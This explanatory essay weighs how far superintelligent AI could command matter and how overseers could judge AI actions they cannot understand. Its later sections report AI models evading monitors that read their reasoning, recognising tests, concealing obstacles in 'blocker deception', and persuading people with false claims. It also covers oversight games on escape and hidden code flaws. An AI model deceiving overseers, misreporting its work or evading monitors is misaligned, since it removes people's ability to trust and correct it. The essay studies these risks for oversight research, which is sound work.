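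Evolution also can't plan. It has great difficulty reaching a design that needs several changes at once if each change is useless without the others. Suppose a feature needs five genes and each is present in 10% of a population. Only one individual in 100,000 will have all five, so natural selection can rarely favour the combination. Even a useful mutation spreads slowly. One that gives a 3% advantage in reproduction takes an average of 768 generations, or about 19,000 years for humans, to spread through a population of 100,000.

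The giraffe has a nerve that runs from its brain down its neck, around an artery near the heart, and back up to its throat. In fish, the corresponding nerve took a direct route. As necks grew longer, the nerve grew too, and rerouting it would have required several changes at once. An engineer could draw the shorter route in a minute, but making a healthy giraffe with it would be much harder.

In 1998, Robert Freitas, who writes about medical nanotechnology, designed an artificial red blood cell to estimate how much better than biology a machine could be. It would be a hollow sphere of diamond or corundum, a thousandth of a millimetre across, holding oxygen at 1,000 times atmospheric pressure. Freitas calculated that it could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells, and that someone with enough artificial cells could hold their breath for about four hours.

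Nobody can build this cell, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the exact design might not work. They argue that some other design probably would, since engineers need only one that works. They are probably right that designs much better than biology's exist. But engineers also have to find one they can make with the tools they have, and calculations about a finished cell don't help with that.

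### Drexler and Smalley

The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed making such things by mechanosynthesis, in which a machine would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot. Chemists usually mix molecules and let them collide at random. Drexler analysed mechanosynthesis in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. One of the parts he designed is a gear assembly of about 3,500 atoms, compared with about 10,000 in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood.

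Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought that molecular assemblers could never work. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters between Smalley and Drexler. Smalley had argued that a machine would need several "fingers" to control the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held.

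Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers and, like enzymes and ribosomes, didn't need them. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so a machine only has to position the molecule as a whole.

Smalley then asked about the enzymes. The known ones work in water, and he argued that nothing that works in water can make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He asked what other chemistry Drexler had in mind, if any. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. They would use conveyors and positioning devices, and could carry out a million or more steps a second as reliably as the switches in a computer work. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "very, very short".

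Drexler answered the objection about fingers well, since ribosomes do precise chemistry without them. But Smalley was right to ask for a list of reactions, and Drexler didn't give one in his letters. Smalley went too far when he treated the lack of a working strategy as a sign that the idea could not work. In the opening letter, Drexler had quoted Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong.

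Later critics mostly doubted how well such machines would perform. In his 2004 book *Soft Machines*, the physicist Richard Jones argued that heat constantly shakes parts this small and that their surfaces stick together, so soft designs like biology's may suit the scale better than rigid ones. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of these systems.

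Experimenters have since carried out some mechanosynthesis. In 2026 researchers at CBN Nano Technologies reported pressing molecules against chosen sites on a silicon surface at −269°C, so that each molecule left behind a pair of carbon atoms. They succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts, and also joined pairs into chains of four. They used no enzymes or water, so mechanical positioning can direct at least some reactions as Drexler described.

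The success rate was 93%, which is impressive for an experiment but much too low for a factory. Placing the 3,500 atoms of Drexler's gear assembly two at a time would take 1,750 steps. To have an even chance of finishing without a mistake, a machine could fail no more than about once in 2,500 steps. It could fail more often if it could detect and repair its errors, as cells do when they copy DNA. The experiment also involved only one kind of reaction, so Smalley's list could still be short.

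### Experiments, machines and resources

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could probably develop this kind of technology quickly, because they see it as mostly a problem of thinking. They say in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that this is a guess, and that the argument of their book doesn't depend on it. Their "best wild guess" in the book is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life.

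In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy Lee accepts that AI may surpass people fairly soon but doubts that intelligence would give it as much power as Yudkowsky and Soares claim. He thinks this claim is the weakest part of their case. He also finds a tension in their book, which argues that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the specific results of evolution, and that developers can't predict what they will get when they train an AI. Lee believes that living cells are also too complex for anyone to understand fully, so a superintelligence would have to test its designs in the laboratory, which is slow and often produces surprises.

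The tension is smaller than Lee suggests, because designing something is different from predicting what evolution will produce. Engineers can choose parts whose behaviour they can calculate. Drexler analysed computers made of sliding diamond rods because they were easier to analyse than electronic ones, even though he didn't think they were the best possible. But the first tools would probably have to come from proteins and ribosomes, which nobody designed to be easy to predict.

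Protein folding shows how far computation can replace experiments. Finding the shape of one protein in the laboratory could take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could, so biologists can now often skip the experiment. But AlphaFold had learned from about 170,000 structures that people had worked out by experiment over five decades. A superintelligence might learn more from the same data, but it would have to collect its own data to answer questions that nobody has yet investigated.

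An inventor also needs resources. Lee points out that the physicists of the Manhattan Project were more intelligent than the politicians they worked for, but they could make a bomb only because the US government paid for enormous factories. None of them gained much political power from the work. An AI acting on its own would start with far less than governments and large companies have. This is a good argument that intelligence wouldn't give instant command of matter, though the physicists are an imperfect comparison because few of them were trying to take power. An AI that was trying to take power could also earn money and hire people.

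*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in Reason, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. This definition combines understanding with acting, so it already assumes that a very intelligent system has power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also separate intelligence from power in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work.

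The physicist Damon Binder argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that slow adoption would delay rapid growth by a few years at most, rather than decades. In his view, AIs that could do any human job would enter the economy more like new skilled workers than like a new kind of machine, and robots could do the physical work. If a $30,000 robot replaced labour costing $30 an hour and worked around the clock, it would pay for itself in six weeks.

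Binder used official US data on what 402 industries buy from each other to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. With no new technology, it could double its output about once a year. But it would start from today's economy, which has few autonomous robots and not enough machine tools to make them quickly. Binder therefore expects the first doubling of total production to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two.

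Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a similar process in three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them, and finally nanotechnology takes over. It estimates that the first stage alone could raise physical output about tenfold, with workers twice as productive, organisations run three times better, and twice as many people doing manual work. The time output takes to double could eventually fall to days or weeks. That would be great command of matter, but on this account people would have had a long time to see it coming. Cotra's much faster forecast requires some way to skip most of the building, and nanotechnology is the main candidate.

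### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Lee also thinks that battles and elections are too complex for anyone to predict, however intelligent. This is hard to prove for an election, but *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) proves something similar for a simple game. AI Impacts, the research group that published the analysis, contrasts pinball, where no one can plan more than a few bounces ahead, with chess, where it is possible to play much better than the best humans.

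Heninger imagines a ball bouncing between three round discs on a flat, frictionless table. Each disc has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap between any two discs, *L*, is 5 cm. He compares two possible paths for the ball that start parallel and a tiny distance *d* apart.

1. The two paths hit the curved edge of a disc at slightly different places, where the surface faces in slightly different directions. The difference in angle is at least *d*/*R*.
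2. A ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrives, so this difference doubles. The paths now diverge by an angle of at least 2*d*/*R*.
3. The ball travels at least *L* before it hits another disc. By then the paths are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart, which is 5*d*.

So each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by at least five, and *N* bounces multiply it by at least 5^*N*. If you know the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, then after 12 bounces the uncertainty is at least 5^12 × 10^−10 metres, or about 2.4 cm. That is larger than the radius of a disc, so you can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it.

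| Initial uncertainty | Bounces until it exceeds the disc's radius |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 0.1 millimetres | 4 |
| 0.001 millimetres | 7 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |

Measuring a million times more precisely, from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, extends the prediction by only eight bounces. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes this feature of chaotic systems as ignorance spreading leftwards along a written number, from the last decimal places to the digits that matter. More intelligence doesn't help, because the rules of the game are already known and the missing information is about the ball. Quantum mechanics also prevents anyone from getting much beyond atomic precision, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain, and the prediction fails after a similar number of bounces.

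Heninger concludes that chaotic systems limit the abilities of anyone who interacts with them. But he also explains how professionals get good at pinball. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it carefully at a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them, and keep it away from the parts of the table where its path is chaotic, so they don't need to predict 12 bounces.

The main reply to the argument from chaos is that a good planner prefers plans that will work whatever the unpredictable parts do. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain on a particular day next month, but an architect can put a roof on the house. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that humans achieve a great deal in the same chaotic world, so chaos would limit a superintelligence to roughly human achievements only if people had already found nearly all the regularities worth using. There is no good reason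 to assume that they have.

An agent can also make a chaotic system behave more predictably. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically, but rapidly vibrating its support can hold it upright. Gwern Branwen, quoted by a reader in an Understanding AI discussion, argues that faster control, better prediction and stronger intervention can substitute for each other. His example is the tokamak, a machine that holds extremely hot gas for nuclear fusion. Nobody can predict the gas's motion for long, and it would escape within milliseconds if nothing held it. Fairly simple control systems contain it by measuring and correcting its motion very quickly.

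However, feedback only works while the agent can keep measuring and correcting. It helps to steer a factory, but it can't correct a message after someone has read it, or a probe that is too far away to receive instructions in time. Opponents, unlike a hot gas, can also make corrections of their own. Feedback is a strong answer to the claim that chaos would make a superintelligence powerless, but it doesn't show that the superintelligence could control everything.

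Relying on feedback also makes one kind of opacity unavoidable. An agent that works this way doesn't know its later steps in advance, because they depend on what it will measure. Even a completely honest agent could therefore give its overseers only its goal, its rule for responding, and the limits it would stay within, rather than a full list of steps to approve.

### Estimating what a known number of workers could build

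Epoch AI proposes to replace general arguments about magic with estimates for particular technologies:

1. Choose a technology and define it precisely.
2. Assume a certain number of AI workers, with a stated level of ability, speed and access to machines.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop it, or what resources they would need.

This extends exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physics what people could build before anyone can build it. The Russian teacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did this for space travel in 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. His equation relates the speed a rocket gains, *v*, to the speed of its exhaust, *u*:

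*v* = *u* × ln(mass with fuel ÷ mass without fuel)

A rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres a second to escape the Earth. If gunpowder exhaust leaves at about 1 kilometre a second, the fuelled rocket has to weigh around 73,000 times as much as the empty one. With liquid hydrogen and oxygen, whose exhaust can reach about 4.5 kilometres a second, it has to weigh only about 12 times as much. These figures leave out air resistance and the speed lost to gravity while the engines burn, but Tsiolkovsky could tell from them which fuel to work on without knowing how to build the pumps.

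The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke worked out that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay signals around nearly all the world, about 19 years before anyone used satellites this way. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples and that the failures might look much worse. It also says that showing a technology is feasible is easier than predicting when people will have it.

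Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* appears to be the only public example of exploratory engineering combined with explicit assumptions about AI. Binder asks how quickly a solar power system could produce the energy needed to build another. Today's large solar installations take about a year, partly because their panels have to last for decades. An economy that doubles every few weeks doesn't need panels that durable, so Binder designs a thin plastic film that lasts a year, weighs about 100 grams per square metre, and rolls out across the ground like the sheeting farmers use. Iron-air batteries store power for the night, and aluminium cables carry it 1,000 kilometres.

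This system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about 10 days. If it used all its output to build more of itself, it could double in 0.69 times as long, or about 7 days, because the new panels would also supply energy for building. Binder then accounts for what this simple calculation omits.

| What the estimate includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make and install the grid | 7 days |
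| Energy to build the factories and machines as well | 13 days |
| Time for processing materials and building factories as well | 16 days |

Factories matter more in a fast-growing economy because most of them are new and have had little time to make up for the energy used to build them. Moving materials between sites would cause further delays. Binder finds that the best designs would still double within about a month even if every link in the supply chain took an extra 12 days.

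Binder's estimate allows for decades of engineering progress, so it covers how fast the system could grow once people or AIs had developed it, but not how soon that would be. The system needs solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale. At 100 terawatts, about five and a half times the world's present power, the panels would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium. A system that doubled every 16 days would grow from present levels to that size in about 40 days. Binder thinks seawater could supply more iodine and that designs without caesium should be possible. He is less sure about robots and computer chips, which have longer supply chains and might hold back the rest of the economy.

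Nanotechnology wouldn't remove these limits. A nanotechnological grid that stored energy overnight and sent it across a country would still need batteries and cables, so *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* predicts that it would also take weeks to double. Binder can't rule out doubling in several days if every machine used its power where it was generated. Yudkowsky and Soares, drawing on Drexler, describe microscopic factories that double every hour. Some algae double every couple of hours, so such speeds aren't absurd for something microscopic, but algae don't generate electricity or send energy over long distances, as an industrial economy must.

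Epoch AI argues that people can reason about what a superintelligence could do, even if they can't model a mind much cleverer than theirs, by starting with AIs they do know how to model. If a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts, could build molecular nanotechnology in five years, then a billion smarter AIs could do it at least as fast, even if nobody could foresee how. This sets only an upper limit on the time, so if the expert-level AIs would need 50 years, the smarter ones might still find a shortcut.

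### Limits that apply to any method

Human-level estimates thus give a minimum for what a superintelligence could do, and known physics gives a maximum. Present technology is much closer to that maximum for some tasks than for others.

| Task | Approximate room for improvement |
|---|---|
| Making iron or aluminium with less energy | 2 times |
| Predicting more bounces in Heninger's pinball, starting from 0.1 mm precision | 3 times |
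| Repaying the energy in a solar power system sooner | 100 times |
| Carrying more oxygen in the same volume of blood cells | At least 236 times, if Freitas is right |
| Storing text in less space | More than a million times |

The first row compares the energy used by the world's best aluminium plants with the thermodynamic minimum. According to *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, the best plants use only about twice that minimum, and decades of effort have hardly improved the ratio. A superintelligence could make aluminium plants cheaper, quicker to build or easier to run, but it couldn't make aluminium with a hundredth of the energy. It would have much more room to surprise us in medicine or data storage.

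In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, another page of their online companion, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the particular technologies in their book are guesses. They consider it "an easier call" that a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits. It may do so eventually, but not necessarily quickly or in every field. Getting closer to the minimum energy usually requires more elaborate equipment, so even a perfect engineer might stop well short of it.

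Physical limits are useful even when the method is unknown. Turning ore into a tonne of aluminium takes at least 29 billion joules of energy, about as much as an American home gets from the electricity grid in nine months. This minimum depends on the starting material and the product rather than the process, so it applies even to processes nobody has thought of yet. If a sealed factory had used half that much energy in total, inspectors would know it hadn't made a tonne of aluminium from ore, even if they understood none of its machines. This inference could fail if the known laws of physics were wrong, but thermodynamics has passed far more tests than any theory about what a superintelligence would do.

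Such limits are most informative about large physical projects. Covering a desert with solar panels takes a minimum amount of material and energy, and a spacecraft can't arrive before light would. The limits are much less informative about actions that need hardly any material or energy. A few grams of a new drug, a change to a computer program or a persuasive letter would fit easily within every limit in the table, so people could infer little about its effects from physics.

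## What overseers can do about actions they do not understand

Overseers can use physical limits to spot an impossible claim about aluminium, but those limits are little help in judging a new drug or a letter. For most of what a superintelligence might propose, overseers would have to judge the action itself. Their options depend partly on how hard the action is to understand.

Suppose an AI manages a reservoir that supplies a city. In a dry spring, it asks permission to release a third of the water. If the request is only surprising, a short explanation is enough. The AI explains that the snow upstream holds more water than the reservoir has room for, and that warm rain is due on Thursday. The engineers check the snow gauges and agree. For smaller releases, they might let the AI act first and explain afterwards.

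The AI may instead rely on a theory of groundwater that none of the engineers knows. The release is then unexplained, and the engineers can ask the AI to teach them the theory if there is time before it rains. If the AI's schedules have worked for twenty years but nobody can say why, the schedules are verified but not understood. The engineers can still test this release, for instance by letting out 1% of the water and measuring the river. If no human could ever follow the AI's reasons, teaching would not help, and the engineers could only rely on results or refuse the release.

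In practice, they may not know which grade they are dealing with. An engineer who is lost in the third lecture can't tell whether she needs ten more or whether no number would be enough. She can decide anyway if she has some idea of the stakes. Suppose a good release would gain the city *G*, compared with refusing, and a bad one would cost it *L*. If the release is good with probability *p*, approving it is better on average when:

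*p* > *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If the possible loss from a request equals the possible gain, an overseer should approve it when it is more than 50% likely to be good. If the loss is ten times the gain, she needs 91%, and if it is a hundred times, 99%. So if an AI's record makes an odd request 79% likely to be good, she should approve it only in the first case.

### Three grounds for approval

Overseers can raise their confidence in an action by seeing its result, by running an independent check, or by getting an explanation.

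Overseers can learn from an action's results without understanding the action. The engineers who release 1% of the water, for example, learn something even if they don't understand the AI's theory. But results come only after the action, which is too late if the harm is permanent. In the 2010 flash crash, anyone could see within minutes that the large sale was going badly, but by then the program had sold tens of thousands of contracts.

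Repeated good results also provide only limited evidence of safety. If an action has a chance *q* of causing a disaster each time, the chance of *n* safe trials in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which falls below 5% once *q* is more than about 3/*n*. So 1,000 safe trials are good evidence against a disaster rate above 1 in 333, but a rate of 1 in 1,000 would often produce the same record. Even this evidence applies to future trials only if they resemble the earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in the company's tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

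Overseers can sometimes have an action checked independently before it is taken. The best example is the proof checker Lean, which would let mathematicians rely on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had read. Few plans outside mathematics can be checked this way. Even in software, a client has trouble checking a large block of code from a contractor. Formal verification tools can in principle prove that the code does what the client wants and has no security holes, but the client must first state exactly what they want in a formal language, which can take as much work as writing the program.

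Lean also can't check whether people have proved the statement they meant to prove. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts only had to read a few lines to check this. For the reservoir, somebody would have to define what counts as a good release. If the definition counted only flooded houses and dry taps, a plan that killed all the fish downstream could pass.

People can also get the answer key wrong, so an overseer who trusts it may reject good work. In the physics test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, several answers that the examiners first marked wrong turned out to be right; the model had found errors in the experts' solutions. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, considers this the most remarkable part of the results.

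### Explanations that persuade without being true

An AI can also explain an action before taking it, and it can offer an explanation for almost any plan. People may accept a false one.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations, to test how well AI can change people's minds. In the first, people in the UK rated how much they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and had done about eight hours of paid research.

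The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. Most of the debaters returned for a second round after about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI. In a separate experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers.

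The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could write. It sent 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

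The people being persuaded could hardly tell false claims from accurate ones. Their sense that a persuader had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. They were also just as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. So an engineer who feels well taught by the AI's lecture has little evidence that the lecture was true.

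The engineers have some advantages over these volunteers. They know the subject, they can look things up, and they will suffer if they are wrong. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade, whereas an honest adviser would not put persuasion above everything else. But a superintelligence would presumably be far more persuasive than the models in the study. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months, but this would do little to help an overseer who had approved something irreversible before the effect faded.

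The experiment suggests a simple precaution, which is to make the AI explain itself slowly and briefly. If each claim takes ten minutes to check, 12 claims take two hours and 37 take more than six. But even at human speed, the AI was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, so overseers would still have to check its claims.

### Is checking easier than producing?

How much these grounds are worth depends on a dispute between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI-safety researcher. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky argued that no AI output powerful enough to save the world would also be one that people could check first. The argument goes roughly like this:

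1. If people could already find the plan themselves, they wouldn't need the AI.
2. So the plan will depend on things that the AI has worked out and people don't know.
3. The plan takes effect in a world that people only partly understand.
4. So people can't work out all its consequences by inspecting it.

Christiano replied that this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his view, it doesn't match experience in research and development, where checking a solution is much easier than producing one in virtually every field. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces many of its author's disagreements with Christiano to one belief Christiano holds, that people can generally verify solutions easily. Others objected that this overstates his position, since he accepts that it is hard to tell whether a job candidate will be any good.

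Checking something can be easier or harder than producing it. It takes a while to discover that 8,633 is 89 times 97, but only one multiplication to check it. By contrast, anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. An overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program, though, because she can reject any that arrives without a simple proof that it stops. Checking is therefore much easier when the overseer can make the producer show that the product is good.

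A proposed drug is a fair test of both arguments. Chemists often estimate that about 10^60 small molecules could be drugs, so finding a good one is very hard. But to check an AI's suggestion, they only need to make and test that one molecule. They don't have to understand it or trust the AI's account of how it works. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, even though experts had a plausible reason to think each one would work. The trials revealed problems that the experts' explanations had missed, which strongly supports Christiano.

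But a trial doesn't find every problem. If 3,000 patients take the drug and none of them suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the drug would harm 10,000 of every ten million people who took it. Some harms also appear too late for a trial to catch. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in those women's daughters. And drug trials are designed to catch accidental harms, so they give less protection against a designer who means harm.

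Searching hard for something that passes a test also makes passing it less informative, even if nobody intends harm. Suppose the early laboratory tests wrongly pass one harmful molecule in 10,000. If chemists pick 100 candidates by hand and all are harmful, the chance that any will pass is about 1%. If an AI screens a billion harmful molecules against a simulation of the same tests, about 100,000 will pass. The program that designed gravitational-wave detectors similarly exploited its scoring.

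So Christiano is mostly right about drugs. People could get a lot of useful chemistry from an AI much better at it than they are, provided they kept running trials. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for plans that take effect everywhere at once and can't be undone. For example, geneticists could release mosquitoes with a gene that spreads through the wild population and makes it die out. They could test the mosquitoes in cages first, but only the release would fully test what happens to an ecosystem once the wild population is gone.

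Yudkowsky thinks only a drastic act could stop others from building a dangerous superintelligence. Christiano rejects that premise, and people who share his view expect a lot of ordinary work to add up, including safety research done by AI. For that to succeed, people would need to be able to tell good safety research from bad.

### Judging research proposals

In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI-safety researchers scored research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. They scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

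| Which judgements count | Estimated agreement between researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| Those made with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The same, with at least two points out of five between the proposals | 77% |

At first, the researchers agreed about which AI-written proposals were better only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the text. Discussion increased agreement, as did leaving out the close calls. But the researchers could agree and still be wrong, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones succeeded.

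Baig and colleagues then tested AI models on 92 of the clearest comparisons. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and almost all the models' scores were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. A model would lose marks for disagreeing with the researchers whether its judgement was worse than theirs or better, so the test can't distinguish a bad judge from one who sees something the researchers have missed. An overseer would have the same difficulty with a superintelligence.

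AI does much better when experiments settle the matter. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight research problems in AI development. Each model designed experiments, a separate AI agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. To reach the same score, the best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, though the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much. The tasks differed from those in TASTE, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that how the work is graded matters as much as the model's ability.

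Anthropic took this into account when it set AI agents to work on alignment research in August 2026. It had them work on failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception, and noted an argument that automated researchers are more dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement would miss their errors. In small models, the agents reduced all ten failures they worked on. But Anthropic acknowledges that its tests are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and that it did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

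### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they act. Overseers can read this text, or have another AI read it. Unlike an explanation, the text is written to get the task done, not to convince anyone. If it faithfully records the model's reasoning, it can reveal what the model is trying to do before the model does it.

OpenAI's September system card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on the model's reasoning about how people will grade or reward it. This is useful to know because a model that is thinking about its grade may behave differently when nobody is grading it.

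The latest results suggest that overseers can't count on this source. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the system card for the models OpenAI released in November. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was in a test, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The models could also fail to report an obstacle to their work, such as a missing file, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls "blocker deception". They did this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, although extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool made it much less common.

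An earlier result was more encouraging. In 2025, Anthropic found that monitoring both the reasoning and the outputs of the models of the time prevented them from reasoning about harmful tasks undetected. The two companies tested different models in different ways, so their results don't measure a decline, but they do show why a finding about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

Honest reasoning can also be too long to read. One person reading without a break would need more than 30 years to finish the 6 billion tokens from the Fermat project. Overseers would have to delegate nearly all of the reading to AI, and would then need some reason to trust that AI.

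### Weaker judges and stronger systems

Research on scalable oversight tries to provide that reason. One proposal is for people to check a modestly capable AI, which checks a slightly stronger one, and so on. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or correctly judge a "Houdini", and measured how skill at each role rose with general ability.

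The table gives the chance that oversight succeeds when the strongest system is 400 Elo points above the first overseer in general ability. At that gap, the stronger side would win about ten contests out of eleven.

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
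| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The chances are even lower for larger gaps. Adding steps to the chain helps only up to a point, because every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over an equally able opponent, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. If it oversees a system 400 points stronger in a single step, the ability gap cancels its advantage and it succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time.

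These games were played between models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, so the percentages are weak evidence about any real system. Some results are also less alarming than they look. Stronger models got more flawed programs past the Guards only because more of their programs worked, and the flaws in working programs were no better hidden. Role-playing an escape is also very different from carrying one out. The most useful finding may be the difference between the games. In Debate, smarter judges did better while smarter debaters gained almost nothing, so Engels and colleagues recommend looking for forms of oversight with that property. Even so, a success rate of about one in two is far below what people accept for aircraft or nuclear reactors.

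In a debate, two AIs argue opposite sides, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In experiments by Khan and colleagues in 2024, the debaters could read a story that the judges couldn't. Human judges answered questions about the story correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. This is encouraging because overseers would also know less than the debaters. But these debaters could quote the story, whereas debaters arguing about a plan for the future would have no such text to quote.

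Long arguments are harder for debate to handle. If an argument has 100 steps and each is 99% likely to be right, there is a 37% chance that all of them are. An honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to identify the faulty step. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites theoretical work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues on when debate stays reliable despite such arguments. Judges also have weaknesses, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats people's tendency to favour what they already believe as another challenge for scalable oversight.

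Earlier researchers tried to make the stronger system's work easier to check. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model could verify. People also found these solutions easier to check, but the model got fewer problems right than one trained only to get the correct answer. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues had people answer hard questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. People with the chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone or people without it. Today's models are far stronger than that chatbot, and an ordinary person may be able to add much less to their work.

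### Permitting only what people understand

Since every ground for approval can fail, overseers might adopt a stricter rule and forbid any action that people don't understand. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores such rules by imagining the memoirs of humans who serve ants and asking what the ants could sensibly have told them to do.

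In one memoir, the humans are free to act as they like, and they enjoy killing anteaters that threaten an ant colony. They cover much of the land with anteater farms so that they can release anteaters next to the ants and then spear the anteaters. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they can't form the concept of a farm. The rule requiring permission would protect the ants, because the humans could never have got that permission.

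In another memoir, the humans may study whatever they want but may take only actions that ants would recognise. When a fungus strikes, they identify it and steer infected ants away from the others. An antifungal drug would save the colonies, but the rule forbids it because the ants couldn't understand it, and many colonies die. Under a strict version of the same rule, human doctors would have gone without aspirin for decades, and they still couldn't use lithium.

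Conitzer considers that AI may not be so far ahead of us, and that people could usefully weigh in on its decisions with a lot of effort and help. He finds this more plausible if language, culture and AI teachers let human understanding keep growing, but doesn't see how anyone could be confident of it. If he is right to doubt it, the rule would block more of the best actions as AI improved, because people couldn't follow them. Some people might accept that. A world with slower medical progress and no anteater farms could still be the better choice, particularly while nobody knows how to tell a helpful superintelligence from a harmful one.

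In practice, overseers can only apply the rule to what they *think* they understand. If an AI needs them to understand before it gets permission, it has a reason to make them feel that they do, and people in the persuasion study got that feeling from false claims as readily as from true ones. A better standard would require overseers to use the explanation. The four grandmasters had to solve new puzzles after studying AlphaZero's ideas. Engineers could likewise use the AI's groundwater theory to predict the level of a well the AI hadn't mentioned. If they get it right several times, they have learned something real about groundwater, though the AI could still have other reasons for the release.

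Overseers also can't apply the rule to each step of an agent that acts faster than people can read, so they have to approve the agent instead of its individual actions. Arbital points out that anyone who approves the design of a smarter agent must do so without knowing exactly what it will observe, think or do. They have to base their approval on a general statement, such as "whatever it observes, its action will stay within these limits".

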